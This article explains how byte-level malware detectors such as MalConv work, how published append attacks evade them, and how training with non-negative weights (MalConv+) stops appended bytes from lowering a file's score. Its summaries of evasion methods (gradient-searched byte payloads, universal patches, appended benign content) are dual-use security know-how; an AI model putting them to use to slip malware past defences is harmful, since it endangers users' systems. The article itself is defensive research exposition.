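# Non-negative weight neural networks for byte-level malware detection

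## How does a byte-level malware detector read a program?

A byte-level malware detector is a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, that judges from a file's raw bytes whether a program is malicious. It learns which properties are suspicious from a large collection of files already labeled "malicious" or "benign", rather than checking a list it was given. The best-known is MalConv, which Raff, Barker and colleagues introduced for Windows programs in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017). Within about a year, several groups had shown that an attacker could often fool it by adding harmless-looking bytes to a malicious file. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues responded in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) by training the same network with no negative weights, so that added content could raise a file's malware score but, in theory, never lower it. How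 well this works depends on how a Windows program is laid out on disk and what the network computes from it.

MalConv is a static detector, which judges a file without running it. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), the paper behind a public dataset of 1.1 million Windows files, contrasts this with dynamic detection, which runs the program and records its behaviour. Static detection is formally undecidable, so no static method can be right about every possible program, but it can stop a malicious file before it runs. Dynamic detection needs a specially prepared virtual machine for every file, which takes considerable resources, and some malware can detect the virtual machine and change its behaviour there.

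Most static detectors work on features that experts have chosen, such as the functions a program imports or the sizes of its parts. Choosing good features takes detailed knowledge of Windows and machine code, and experts have to keep revising them as malware authors adapt. Malware also breaks the rules of the file format fairly often, which can make the features hard to extract. Raff, Barker and colleagues wanted a network that could work directly from the bytes instead.

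### The file on disk

Windows programs use the Portable Executable format, or PE. When someone starts a program, a part of Windows called the loader reads the file's headers, maps selected parts of the file into memory, and hands control to the program's first instruction. From beginning to end, a PE file contains:

- A DOS header and a DOS stub, which survive from the days of MS-DOS. The stub is a tiny program whose only job is to print a message that the file needs Windows.
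- The PE header, which gives the type of processor, the number of sections and a few other characteristics.
- The optional header, which is optional only in name. It gives the address of the first instruction, the alignment that sections must respect, and a directory of pointers to important tables, such as the list of functions the program imports from elsewhere.
- The section table, with one entry per section: its name, its position and size in the file, its address in memory, and whether the program may read, write or execute it.
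- The sections themselves, which hold the code, the data, and resources such as icons.
- Sometimes, trailing bytes after the last section. The loader does not map these into memory. Debugging information can sit there, for example.

Most of these bytes cannot be changed on their own. Altering one byte can turn a machine instruction into a different one. Code also refers to data and other code by address, so moving either means correcting every reference to it, and the headers must match the file's layout. Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) point out in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* that an arbitrary change may break the malicious function or stop the file from loading. In image recognition, by contrast, an attacker can slightly change any pixel and still have a picture.

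Some parts of a Windows program can be changed or added without affecting how it runs, and every attack on MalConv uses some of them. According to *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020), only two values in the DOS header matter to modern Windows: the signature "MZ" at the start and the number that gives the position of the PE header. Section names are for human readers. Matt Pietrek's 2002 guide to the format in MSDN Magazine notes that Windows would accept a section called FOOBAR as readily as one called .text, the customary name for code. Sections have to start at multiples of a fixed size, typically 512 bytes, and the gaps between them contain nothing the program needs. Bytes added to the end of the file don't affect execution, and neither does an extra section that no code uses.

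Fleshman and colleagues argue that a detector cannot reliably strip out unused content before it starts, because malware authors have enough ways to obscure a program that a defender cannot always tell whether a section is unused, even when its contents look random.

With more effort, an author can make larger changes. The main parts of a PE file, and the functions within its code, can go in almost any order as long as the pointers are right. An author can also "pack" a program, which means compressing or encrypting most of it so that it unpacks itself at run time. Many legitimate programs do this, so packing alone is poor evidence of malice.

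### MalConv, layer by layer

Because the contents of a file can be rearranged, Raff, Barker and colleagues designed MalConv to recognise a telling stretch of bytes wherever it appears.

The network reads a file as a sequence of bytes $x_1, x_2, \dots$, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Its input must have a fixed length $d$, about two million bytes (Fleshman and colleagues used 2,100,000). If a file is longer than $d$, the network receives only the first $d$ bytes, so the rest cannot affect the result. If the file is shorter, a padding token fills the empty places, with the value 256 so that it differs from every real byte. The token is supposed to represent the absence of information, as *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) explains, but it passes through all the same layers as a real byte.

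The network then replaces each $x_j$ with $\phi(x_j)$, a row of 8 numbers from a learned table $\phi$ called the embedding. The table has 257 rows, one for each byte value and one for the padding token. Feeding in the byte values directly would treat 65 as close to 66 and far from 200, but these distances mean nothing in a program file, where the same value can be a letter in text, part of an instruction, or a dot in an icon.

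The network then cuts the sequence into windows of 500 bytes that do not overlap. Let $T$ be the number of windows, and let $u_t$ be the list of 4,000 numbers (500 bytes times 8) that describes window $t$. MalConv has 128 filters, and each filter produces one number for each window:

$$h_{k,t} = (w_k \cdot u_t + b_k)\;\sigma(v_k \cdot u_t + c_k)$$

The index $k$ numbers the filters from 1 to 128. The first bracket is the filter's response, which is a weighted sum of the window's 4,000 numbers, with weights $w_k$, plus a constant $b_k$. The second factor is the gate. It applies the sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, to another weighted sum of the same window, with its own weights $v_k$ and constant $c_k$. A gate near 1 leaves the response almost unchanged and a gate near 0 reduces it to almost nothing, so the same response can count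 more in one window than in another.

At this point the network holds 128 numbers for each of several thousand windows. Global max pooling keeps the largest value of each filter and throws away the rest:

$$m_k = \max_{1 \le t \le T} h_{k,t}$$

Raff, Barker and colleagues got worse results when they used averaging instead. They reason that a telling feature may occur only once in a file, and averaging would dilute it with thousands of windows where the filter finds nothing. This matters most when someone has injected a small piece of malware into an otherwise ordinary program.

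The 128 maxima go into a fully connected (or "dense") layer, in which every unit receives every maximum. In the description that *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) gives, the units of this layer use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. A last weighted sum and a sigmoid produce the score:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{128} \beta_i \,\max\big(0,\; q_i + \sum_{k=1}^{128} A_{ik}\, m_k\big)\Big)$$

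$A_{ik}$ is the weight of maximum $k$ in unit $i$ of the dense layer, $q_i$ is that unit's constant, $\beta_i$ is the unit's weight in the final sum, and $\beta_0$ is the final constant. The score $f(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, and the usual rule is to call the file malware if the score is at least 0.5. Training sets the table $\phi$, all the weights and all the constants, and any weight may come out negative.

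Versions of MalConv differ a little. The 2017 network ends in a softmax with two outputs, "benign" and "malicious", while Fleshman and colleagues use the single sigmoid output shown here. For an ordinary network this makes little difference, because a two-way softmax is the same as a sigmoid applied to the difference between the two outputs. Many later versions use windows of 512 bytes. In *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection*, Raff, Fleshman and colleagues (2021) say these work better because compilers align code to powers of two. The copy that Demetrio and colleagues attacked accepts only 1 MB.

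The network is tiny by current standards. With 512-byte windows, the embedding has 2,056 parameters, the filters and gates have 1,048,832, and the dense and output layers have 16,641, for a total of 1,067,529. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) reports the same total for its copy. The 2017 paper gives 134,632, which is too low for an 8-number embedding, because the filters and gates alone would need about a million. Training took a lot of memory because the network had to store intermediate results for every position in every file, and two million files took a month on a machine with eight graphics processors. The memory demand is also why the windows are so wide and why there is only one layer of filters.

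With max pooling, each filter passes on a value from only one window of the file. A file at the 2 MB limit has 4,195 windows, by Suciu and colleagues' count, but at most 128 of them affect the score. The contents of all the others could change without affecting it, as long as no filter responded to them more strongly than to its current best window.

Raff, Barker and colleagues used this property to find out where MalConv gets its evidence. In 224 files, they traced each filter's maximum back to its window. They found 26,232 regions that pushed the verdict towards "malicious" and 19,290 that pushed it towards "benign". Around 60% of each group lay in the PE header, and the rest were spread over resources, code and data. The ordinary network therefore uses evidence in both directions, and much of it comes from the headers rather than from what the program does when it runs.

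The design is also limited because no filter covers two distant parts of a file at once. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues give the example of encryption code, which is suspicious in a program that also works with the user's files but much less so in one that doesn't. They conclude that MalConv cannot learn this distinction. That may be slightly too strong, since a dense layer with ReLU units receives both maxima and could combine them, though without information about where in the file either one came from.

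### The attacker, and how researchers keep score

People who write malware want a detector to call it benign, but nobody who writes an honest program wants it called malicious. A defender can therefore concentrate on stopping attackers from changing the label from "malicious" to "benign" and leave the other direction unprotected. Defenders can't do this in image recognition, because an attacker might want to turn any label into any other.

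Fleshman and colleagues design their defence against an additive adversary, an attacker who can add content to a file but cannot remove or change what is already there. If a detector uses yes-or-no features, this attacker can change a "no" to a "yes" but not the reverse. For a PE file, the typical method is an append attack, which puts extra bytes at the end of the file or in an unused section there. The definition excludes packing and any rewriting of the program, among other attacks. Additive attacks are still worth studying because they are easy to carry out and have worked. Fleshman and colleagues cite a survey of attacks on detectors of malicious PDF documents, in which nine out of ten works used only additions. They argue that an attacker has no reason to do anything harder until a defence makes it necessary.

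Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model and all its weights and, in Fleshman and colleagues' definition, the training data too. A black-box attacker can only submit files and observe the detector's output. White-box attacks are the harder test, because a defence that survives one should also survive the black-box version of the same attack.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign files, and a detector flags 900 of the malicious files and 10 of the benign ones.

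- Recall is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, here 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it wrongly flags, here 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious, here 900 out of 910, or about 99%.
- The evasion rate is the share of malicious files, detected before modification, that the detector classifies as benign after it. If an attacker modifies the 900 detected files and 450 get through, it is 50%.
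- AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, equals the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one: 50% for guessing, 100% for a perfect ranking.

Precision depends on the mix of malicious and benign files. On a computer with one malicious file per 1,000 benign ones, the same detector would raise about ten false alarms for each real detection, and its precision would fall to roughly 8%. Antivirus companies therefore insist on very low false positive rates and accept missing some malware to get them. AUC does not depend on the mix, but it covers all thresholds, including many that no company would use.

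On these measures, MalConv did well for a network that takes only raw bytes as input. Raff, Barker and colleagues trained it on about two million files, roughly half of them malicious, and tested it on two collections. On files from an antivirus company, gathered in the same way as the training data, it reached an accuracy of 90.9%, with both classes weighted equally, and an AUC of 98.2%. On a separately gathered collection, its accuracy was 94.0% and its AUC 98.1%. The second test is more convincing because a model that had only memorised quirks of the training data should have done worse there. A simpler model based on short byte sequences did do worse, falling from 91.6% accuracy on the first collection to 82.6% on the second.

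*Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes how research on raw bytes has moved on to Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. MalConv remains a standard point of comparison. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on the same files from 2017 and earlier, and measured each by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On test files from the same period, MalConv scored 0.99 and came second, behind a set of decision trees that uses features chosen by experts. On files dated from 2019 to 2022, MalConv scored 0.52 and the decision trees scored 0.78.

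## Why do appended bytes lower an ordinary detector's score?

MalConv's test results come from files that nobody had altered to fool it. When an attacker appends bytes to a malicious file, the malicious content stays in place and the network's filters still respond to it. The file's score can still fall because, in an ordinary network, evidence that a file is benign lowers the score, and the appended bytes can add such evidence.

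### An example with two filters

Imagine a much smaller network with only two filters. The first responds to something common in malware and has a weight of 2 in the final sum. The second responds to something common in benign programs and has a weight of −3. The constant is −0.2. In one malicious file, the strongest responses of the two filters are 0.9 and 0.4. The final sum, or logit, is then

$$z = 2(0.9) - 3(0.4) - 0.2 = 0.4$$

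The sigmoid turns this into a score of 0.60, so the detector flags the file.

The attacker now appends one window of bytes, to which the filters respond with 0.1 and 0.8. Max pooling keeps the larger value for each filter. The first filter's value stays at 0.9, but the second filter's value rises from 0.4 to 0.8:

$$z = 2(0.9) - 3(0.8) - 0.2 = -0.8$$

The score drops to 0.31 and the file passes as benign, although the network has as much evidence of malice as before.

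Any response above about 0.53 from the second filter would have been enough, because the logit reaches zero at that value. Adding windows with responses of 0.1 and 0.3 would have changed nothing, no matter how many were added. The attacker has to find bytes that produce a higher response from the second filter than anything already in the file. Bytes at the very end of a file can count as much as the program's first instructions, because max pooling keeps only the highest response and discards its position.

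*More Is Never Less* (2026), a paper about Android malware, compares max pooling with adding up all the responses. In a network that adds them up, new content can also cancel malicious evidence, by pulling down a value that counts towards "malware". Max pooling rules this out, because adding to a set of numbers never lowers its maximum. New content can only push the pooled values up, so the attack works only if a higher value somewhere lowers the score. (For MalConv, this ignores the padding tokens that appended bytes replace.)

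In MalConv itself, the pooled values pass through the dense layer first, so no filter has a single fixed weight. In the notation of the previous section, a small rise in the pooled value $m_k$ changes the logit at the rate

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial m_k} = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \beta_i A_{ik}$$

where the sum runs over the units whose input is above zero. If the result is negative, filter $k$ behaves like the second filter in the example. The same filter can help the attacker in one file and hurt in another, because different units are active.

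### Good words in spam

Spammers were exploiting the same weakness more than a decade before MalConv. A simple statistical spam filter gives each word a weight, positive if typical of spam and negative if typical of legitimate mail, and adds up the weights of the words in a message. In 2005 Lowd and Meek studied the "good word" attack, in which a spammer appends words typical of legitimate mail. According to the review *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), they found naive Bayes, a common type of filter, extremely vulnerable whether the spammer got feedback from the filter or had to guess which words would work.

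The attack can also do harm if users train the filter on the padded spam, because the filter then learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate messages.

Fleshman and colleagues later repeated the attack on two filters of their own, this time knowing all the weights. Adding the same seven words to every spam message got all of them past one filter, and four words were enough for the other.

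### Searching for bytes that work

An attacker who can read a spam filter's weights can easily find good words. To fool MalConv, an attacker needs several hundred bytes that together activate the right convolutional filters, and there are far too many combinations to try.

In image recognition, attackers solve this problem with gradients. A gradient shows, for each number in the input, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the output. The attacker then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack. This doesn't work for bytes, because their numerical order has no meaning.

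Two groups independently found the same way around this: Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, and Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*. Both search among the embedding's vectors, because these can vary smoothly. The search leaves the original program unchanged, adjusts the vectors of the appended bytes to lower the score, and then replaces each one with a nearby vector that belongs to a real byte.

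Replacing each vector with the nearest real byte can weaken the attack. Only 256 points in the 8-dimensional space correspond to real bytes, so the nearest one may be some distance from where the search ended. Demetrio and colleagues point out that an attack can succeed on the vectors but fail on the actual file, especially if it converts them back to bytes only once, at the end.

### The first attacks

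Kolosnjaji and colleagues trained a version of MalConv with a one-megabyte input on half of a collection of 9,195 malicious and 4,000 benign files. They used a search to choose up to 10,000 bytes to append to each of 200 malicious files from the other half. When they appended all 10,000 bytes, about 1% of the network's input, 60% of the files evaded detection. Random bytes had little effect. In one file that evaded detection, which they examined more closely, the search had repeatedly used a small group of byte values.

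Kreuk and colleagues reported much higher evasion rates with far fewer bytes. Using a collection of about 18,000 files, they appended between 500 and 999 bytes to each malicious file, enough to fill at least one window, and adjusted those bytes until the network called the file benign. This worked for about 99% of the files, and payloads of up to 2,500 bytes did no better.

They also moved the payload from the end of each file to unused space in the middle, keeping it aligned with the windows. Every file still evaded detection, as one would expect if max pooling ignores position. When they put a payload made for one file into a different file, 75% of the new files evaded detection. They call the payload a "distraction" from the malicious code because the strongest filter responses had moved to it. That word is a little misleading, because the maximum of a filter that responds to malicious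 code moves to the payload only if the payload activates the filter more strongly, which would normally raise the score.

The 99% may not be typical of ordinary detectors. The malicious training files came from a public Microsoft collection without PE headers, and the paper does not mention removing the headers from the benign files. The network may have learned that a normal header means a benign program, which would make it unusually easy to fool.

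Suciu and colleagues tested whether such results held for a detector trained on a realistic amount of data. They compared three copies of MalConv: "Mini", trained on a set about as small as Kolosnjaji and colleagues' collection; a public copy trained on the EMBER dataset; and "Full", trained on 12.5 million files. For each test, they took 400 malicious files that the network had detected and adjusted the appended bytes once instead of repeatedly. The table gives the share of files that evaded detection.

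| Bytes appended | Mini (8,598 files) | EMBER (900,000 files) | Full (12.5 million files) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 26% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 33% | 71% |

The network with the most training data was the easiest to fool. Suciu and colleagues think it had learned more about sequences of bytes, so a single gradient gave the attacker more useful information. Bytes copied from the beginning of benign files instead worked best against Mini, fooling it on up to 9% of files but the other two networks on no more than 2%. This is probably because Mini had memorised particular stretches of the few benign files it was trained on. Random bytes never fooled any of the three.

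Suciu and colleagues attribute the 71% to MalConv's architecture, which keeps each filter's maximum response but not its position. This explains why the payload can work at the end of the file. It also helps to explain why more bytes worked better here, since each extra window is another chance to exceed an existing maximum. But the attack also depends on negative weights. In the two-filter example, the appended window lowered the score through the weight of −3.

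Some files leave no room for the attack. In a sample of 200 malicious files, 13% already exceeded MalConv's two-megabyte limit.

Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Classifiers*, used a MalConv that reads only 250,000 bytes and trained it on 13,040 files. Of 200 malicious files, 123 had room for extra bytes. Appending a patch of 1% of the file's size got 116 of those 123 (94.3%) past the detector. A 5% patch got about 98% past.

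They then built a single universal patch of 10,000 bytes by running the search on many malicious files, averaging the resulting vectors, and converting the average into bytes. The patch worked on 24 of 30 new files, or 80%. With so few files, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 63% to 90%, but even 63% would matter because an attacker can run the computationally heavy search once and reuse the result. Once the patch is known, however, antivirus software can look for it.

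### Why the figures differ

Part of the disagreement comes from which files the researchers counted. The 94.3% leaves out the 77 files that had no room for a patch. As a share of all 200 files, the same result is 58%. Kolosnjaji et al. and Suciu et al. also chose only files small enough to attack, but their networks read far more of each file, so they excluded fewer files.

The searches also differed in length. Kreuk and colleagues continued until they succeeded, Saha and colleagues made ten rounds of changes, and Suciu and colleagues made one, so the 71% is probably an underestimate of what a patient attacker could have done to the Full network. Details of the method also affect the results. When Suciu and colleagues tried to reproduce Kolosnjaji and colleagues' attack, no files evaded detection, and some bytes kept cycling through the same values instead of settling. One known difference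 is that Kolosnjaji and colleagues filled short files with zeros, while Suciu and colleagues used a separate padding token. Demetrio and colleagues later found the attack quite effective against MalConv, though it needed up to about 10 KB to offset the evidence in the header.

Most of the networks were also trained on very little data. A detector trained on a few thousand files may have learned coincidental patterns in them, which an attacker can then imitate. Small training sets can't be the whole explanation, since Fleshman and colleagues evaded a MalConv trained on two million files 95.4% of the time, though they set no limit on how many bytes the attacker could append.

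The low false positive rates that antivirus companies want make it easier to evade detection by appending bytes, because they require a high threshold. Demetrio and colleagues had to set MalConv's threshold at 0.99 to keep false alarms down to 0.1% of benign files. At that threshold, a malicious file that scores 0.995 evades detection if its logit falls by 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the logit would have to fall by 5.3.

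The effect of appending bytes depends on how much of the file the network reads. Demetrio and colleagues also attacked networks that read only the first 100 KB, and appending did little because most of the new bytes fell outside that limit.

### Newer results on ordinary MalConv

Appending bytes was less effective in more recent experiments. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained MalConv on 184,103 Windows files and tried several of the published attacks. Appending random or benign bytes helped at most 1% of files evade detection. Bytes chosen with gradients succeeded on 2.6% of files with 1 KB appended and on 16.8% with 10 KB, far below the rates from 2018 and 2023.

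We can't yet conclude that ordinary MalConv is fairly safe when trained on enough data. Canale's network separated malicious from benign programs almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9993%, but he shows that it did so partly by recognising the tools that developers had used to build the benign programs. When he left one family of tools out of the training data, the network gave 18% of the benign programs built with them a score above 0.999. The network may be hard to evade because it scores unfamiliar programs as malicious, but the resulting false alarms also make it hard to use.

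Benign content is also more dangerous than the 1% suggests. Suciu and colleagues took their benign bytes from the beginning of files. Demetrio and colleagues used a search procedure to choose among pieces of 100 benign programs, guided only by the detector's score. Appending the chosen pieces worked against MalConv and even against a set of decision trees that had resisted their other attacks. In the two-filter example, most benign bytes don't activate the second filter enough, but an attacker who can see the score can keep looking for some that do.

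Ponte and colleagues scored MalConv's robustness at only 0.18, on a scale where 1 means that it keeps detecting files however much an attacker changes them. Their attacks rewrote headers and inserted content inside the file as well as appending bytes, so the score does not measure the effect of appending alone.

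## How do non-negative weights stop appended bytes from lowering the score?

Appended bytes can lower an ordinary MalConv's score because some pooled values count towards "benign". Fleshman and colleagues prevented this by training the network with no weight below zero. They call the result MalConv+ and add a plus sign to the name of any model they train this way. They first make their argument for logistic regression, which is a single weighted sum, and then extend it to networks.

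### Yes-or-no features

Suppose a detector checks a program for $n$ features, each either present ($x_i = 1$) or absent ($x_i = 0$). Logistic regression gives each feature a weight $w_i$, adds a constant $b$ called the bias, and flags the program if

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n + b \ge 0$$

If every weight is zero or above, the weighted sum can't be negative, so a detector with a bias of zero or more would flag every program. The bias $b$ therefore has to be negative, and the detector flags a program when its weighted sum reaches $|b|$.

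A program with none of the features has a sum of zero, so it counts as benign. Adding feature $i$ raises the sum by $w_i$, or leaves it unchanged if $w_i$ is zero. Once a program's sum has reached $|b|$, adding more features cannot bring it below $|b|$.

In an ordinary model, features typical of benign programs would get negative weights. Under the constraint, training pushes those weights to zero, so the features have no effect on the verdict. Benign programs still affect the bias, which must be low enough for the model to classify most of them as benign and so depends on how many suspicious features they usually have. Fleshman and colleagues argue that the benign features themselves help during training because the model uses them to set the bias. It would be more accurate to credit the benign programs, because in a fully trained logistic regression, deleting a feature whose best weight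 is zero would leave the best bias and the other best weights unchanged.

The same reasoning works for counts and other measurements, as long as they are never negative.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, define the general property. Write $x \le x'$ if no feature has a lower value in $x'$ than in $x$. A detector $f$ is monotone if

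$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x')$$

This only helps with features whose values an attacker can raise but not lower. Incer and colleagues, who used decision trees instead of a neural network, went through 13 categories of features, dropped the features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, and kept at least part of eight categories. One of these covers digital signatures. An attacker can easily remove a trusted company's signature but can't easily add one, so the detector can safely treat a signature as evidence that a program is benign. MalConv+ has no equivalent feature, because an attacker can append any bytes.

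### From one sum to a network

The last step of a network with one sigmoid output is a logistic regression on the outputs of the earlier layers. Fleshman and colleagues conclude that the argument for logistic regression also applies to the network if the last layer's inputs and weights are all non-negative. ReLU units suit this design because their outputs are never negative. The single output matters because a softmax over two outputs can let appended bytes lower the score again.

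Constraining only the last layer isn't enough. The score then can't fall unless one of that layer's inputs falls, but a negative weight in an earlier layer could let appended bytes lower one of those inputs. Fleshman and colleagues required non-negative weights in every layer.

A chain of non-decreasing functions is itself non-decreasing. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) applies this rule to networks one layer at a time. A layer computes weighted sums and then applies a function such as ReLU or the sigmoid. A weighted sum never falls as its inputs rise if none of its weights is negative, and ReLU and the sigmoid never fall as their input rises. *Mal2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2021) uses the same argument for a detector that analyses which functions in a program call which others. The detector's network has two parts, and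 constraining only one of them did not make it robust.

In MalConv, the logit changes with a pooled value $m_k$ at the rate $\sum \beta_i A_{ik}$, summed over the active units. If all these weights are non-negative, the rate can't be negative, so increasing any filter's pooled value can't lower the score of any file.

The formula also implies that the rate never falls as pooled values rise, because more ReLU units become active and none switch off. As a side effect, the network can't learn that a second sign of malice adds little once it has found the first. Sartor and colleagues describe this limit more generally, noting that a network with non-negative weights and ReLU can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. They prove that alternating between an activation function that levels off for low inputs and one that levels off for high inputs removes the limit and keeps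 the network monotone.

### Adding windows to a file

The proof needs one more step for a network that reads bytes, because appending bytes adds new windows instead of raising the value of an existing feature.

Suppose a file fills $T$ windows and an attacker appends more, numbered $T+1$ to $T'$. The response $h_{k,t}$ of filter $k$ depends only on the bytes in window $t$, so the first $T$ responses stay the same. The new pooled value is

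$$m'_k = \max(m_k,\; h_{k,T+1},\; \dots,\; h_{k,T'}) \ge m_k$$

No pooled value falls, and because every $A_{ik}$ is non-negative, no unit in the dense layer receives a smaller input:

$$q_i + \sum_{k=1}^{128} A_{ik}\, m'_k \;\ge\; q_i + \sum_{k=1}^{128} A_{ik}\, m_k$$

ReLU preserves this inequality. So does the final sum, because every $\beta_i$ is non-negative, and so does the sigmoid, because it is increasing. The file's new score is therefore at least as high as its old one.

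The proof holds for any number of appended bytes with any values, no matter how much the attacker knows about the network. It also holds at any threshold, since a file that scores 0.995 on the constrained network will still score at least 0.995 after the attack. The proof assumes that the existing windows keep the same bytes and that the new windows don't replace padding, but both assumptions can fail for real files.

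The weights in the embedding, filters and gates determine what each filter responds to, but a maximum over more windows can't fall, whatever the signs of those weights. Non-negative weights in the layers after pooling would therefore be enough to stop appended windows from lowering the score.

Kargarnovin and colleagues say that the embedding prevents MalConv from being monotone, even if all the numbers in the embedding table are non-negative. They are right about changes to existing bytes, because changing a byte from 65 to 66 replaces one row of the table with another, and any of the 8 numbers may go up or down. This doesn't contradict the proof for appended windows, which doesn't need the bytes to have any order. However, the proof gives no protection against an attacker who can overwrite part of the file.

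Max pooling is essential because appended bytes can lower an average but not a maximum. If a filter responds to two windows with 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5. Appending a window with a response of 0.2 lowers the average to 0.4 but leaves the maximum at 0.9. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) built a monotone detector for logs of a program's behaviour. They started from a model that combined minimum, maximum and average pooling, and kept only the maximum. Kargarnovin and colleagues' detector averages over all the functions in a program. Their guarantee covers benign code that an attacker inserts into existing functions, but adding a new function with nothing suspicious in it could still lower the average.

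### The two-filter example again

In the two-filter network, the appended window lowered the score from 0.60 to 0.31 by raising the response of the second filter, which had a weight of −3.

Training with the constraint can't produce such a weight. Suppose it produces weights of 2 and 0 instead, with a bias of −1.4 in place of −0.2. Before the attack, the same file's logit is

$$z = 2(0.9) + 0(0.4) - 1.4 = 0.4$$

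and after it

$$z = 2(0.9) + 0(0.8) - 1.4 = 0.4$$

The score is 0.60 both times. If the appended window also raised the first filter's response to 1.0, the score would rise to 0.65.

The lower bias partly makes up for the loss of the second filter. If neither filter responds, the ordinary network gives a score of 0.45, which is almost enough to flag the file, and the constrained network gives 0.20. The constrained network flags a file only if the first filter's response is at least 0.7. To evade it, an attacker has to bring that response below 0.7 by rewriting or hiding the malicious content, for example by packing the program. The constrained network also can't use the second filter to clear a benign program that activates the first, which makes it somewhat less accurate.

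Fleshman and colleagues illustrate the same effect with images of handwritten digits. They trained a small network to tell ones from zeros, treating "one" as the malware class, and then used gradients to make it mistake a one for a zero. The attack on the ordinary network added a faint round shape like a zero, while the attack on the constrained network had to erase parts of the one.

### Training under the constraint

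Ordinary training repeatedly measures how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Fleshman and colleagues add one operation after each of these steps, which sets every negative weight to zero:

$$w \leftarrow \max(0,\; w - \eta g)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the weight $w$, and $\eta$ is the step size. A weight at zero can become positive again in a later step. In Keras, the software library they used, this update rule takes one extra setting per layer.

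The Keras documentation page *Layer weight constraints* lists separate settings for weights and biases, so the biases can stay unconstrained. A bias adds the same amount before and after the attack, so its sign has no effect on the proof. The network also needs negative biases, because if all the biases were non-negative too, the final sum could never fall below zero and every file would score at least 0.5. Within the dense layer, a negative bias lets a unit respond to combinations of inputs. For example, a unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5 stays at zero when only one input is 1 and becomes active when both are.

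Fleshman and colleagues also left batch normalisation unconstrained in the image networks they trained. Batch normalisation is a common technique for making training faster and more stable. Once training is over, it replaces a value $a$ inside the network with

$$\gamma\,\frac{a - \mu}{s} + \delta$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are a mean and a standard deviation estimated from the training data, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are learned. They reason that this only rescales the weights and shifts the bias, so it can't break the constraint. That is true as long as $\gamma$ is not negative. A negative $\gamma$ would reverse the direction of the effect, and nothing in the method as they describe it rules this out.

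Other researchers enforce the constraint differently. Kargarnovin and colleagues set negative weights to zero only after each full pass through the training data. Weights can become negative in between, so the guarantee depends on doing this once more at the end of training. Chistyakov and colleagues let the stored weights take any sign but use their absolute values in every calculation. Sartor and colleagues mention another common choice, squaring the stored weights, which has the same effect. All these methods give the finished network the same guarantee, though some networks may be easier to train with one method than another.

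### Where the idea came from

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer is penalized for every change to a message and rewarded if the message gets through. In the simplest version, the spammer could only add words, up to 20 per message. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages when the spammer changed nothing, and all 481 when the spammer added the words that worked best against the filter.

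Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that estimates how likely it is that a spammer produced each message by disguising more obvious spam. This filter missed only 93 messages. But it has to assume the spammer follows a particular strategy, and when the spammer and the filter took turns adapting, they never reached a stable outcome. Once the spammer had used certain words, the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then switched to other words, and the first ones became useful again. Non-negative weights avoid this cycle because they don't depend on predicting which words the spammer will add.

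Another early approach was to spread a model's weights evenly over many features. An attacker then has to change more features to evade the model, but evasion is still possible. Fleshman and colleagues report that an earlier group tried a related method on malware, using only features of nearly equal importance, and found it ineffective.

In the 1990s, researchers predicted bond ratings with neural networks whose weights were restricted in sign. *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints* (Chorowski and Zurada, 2015) used non-negative weights to make networks easier to interpret. People understand complicated things more easily when they can relate them to simpler, separate concepts. If a network can only add its features together, one feature can't cancel part of another, and each is more likely to mean something by itself. Chorowski and Zurada tested this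 on handwritten digits and news articles. Fleshman and colleagues adopted the constraint because it separates features in this way and also stops the network from using any features of one class.

Several groups applied monotone models to malware in the first half of 2018. Incer and colleagues presented their decision trees in March, and Chistyakov and colleagues, most of them at the antivirus company Kaspersky, followed in April. Chistyakov's group wanted a detector that could monitor a running program and whose score could only rise as the log grew. Microsoft later credited Incer and colleagues with the proposal and, much like Fleshman and colleagues, explained that an attacker has to remove malicious features to evade a monotone model, because adding clean ones doesn't work.

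### An independent version for Android

*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, June 2018) proposes the same constraint for a network that reads yes-or-no features of Android apps. Kouzemtchenko compares the weakness of an ordinary network to a rule such as "if A and B are present and C is absent, the app is malware", which an attacker can defeat by adding C. A network with one output and no negative weights can't learn such a rule.

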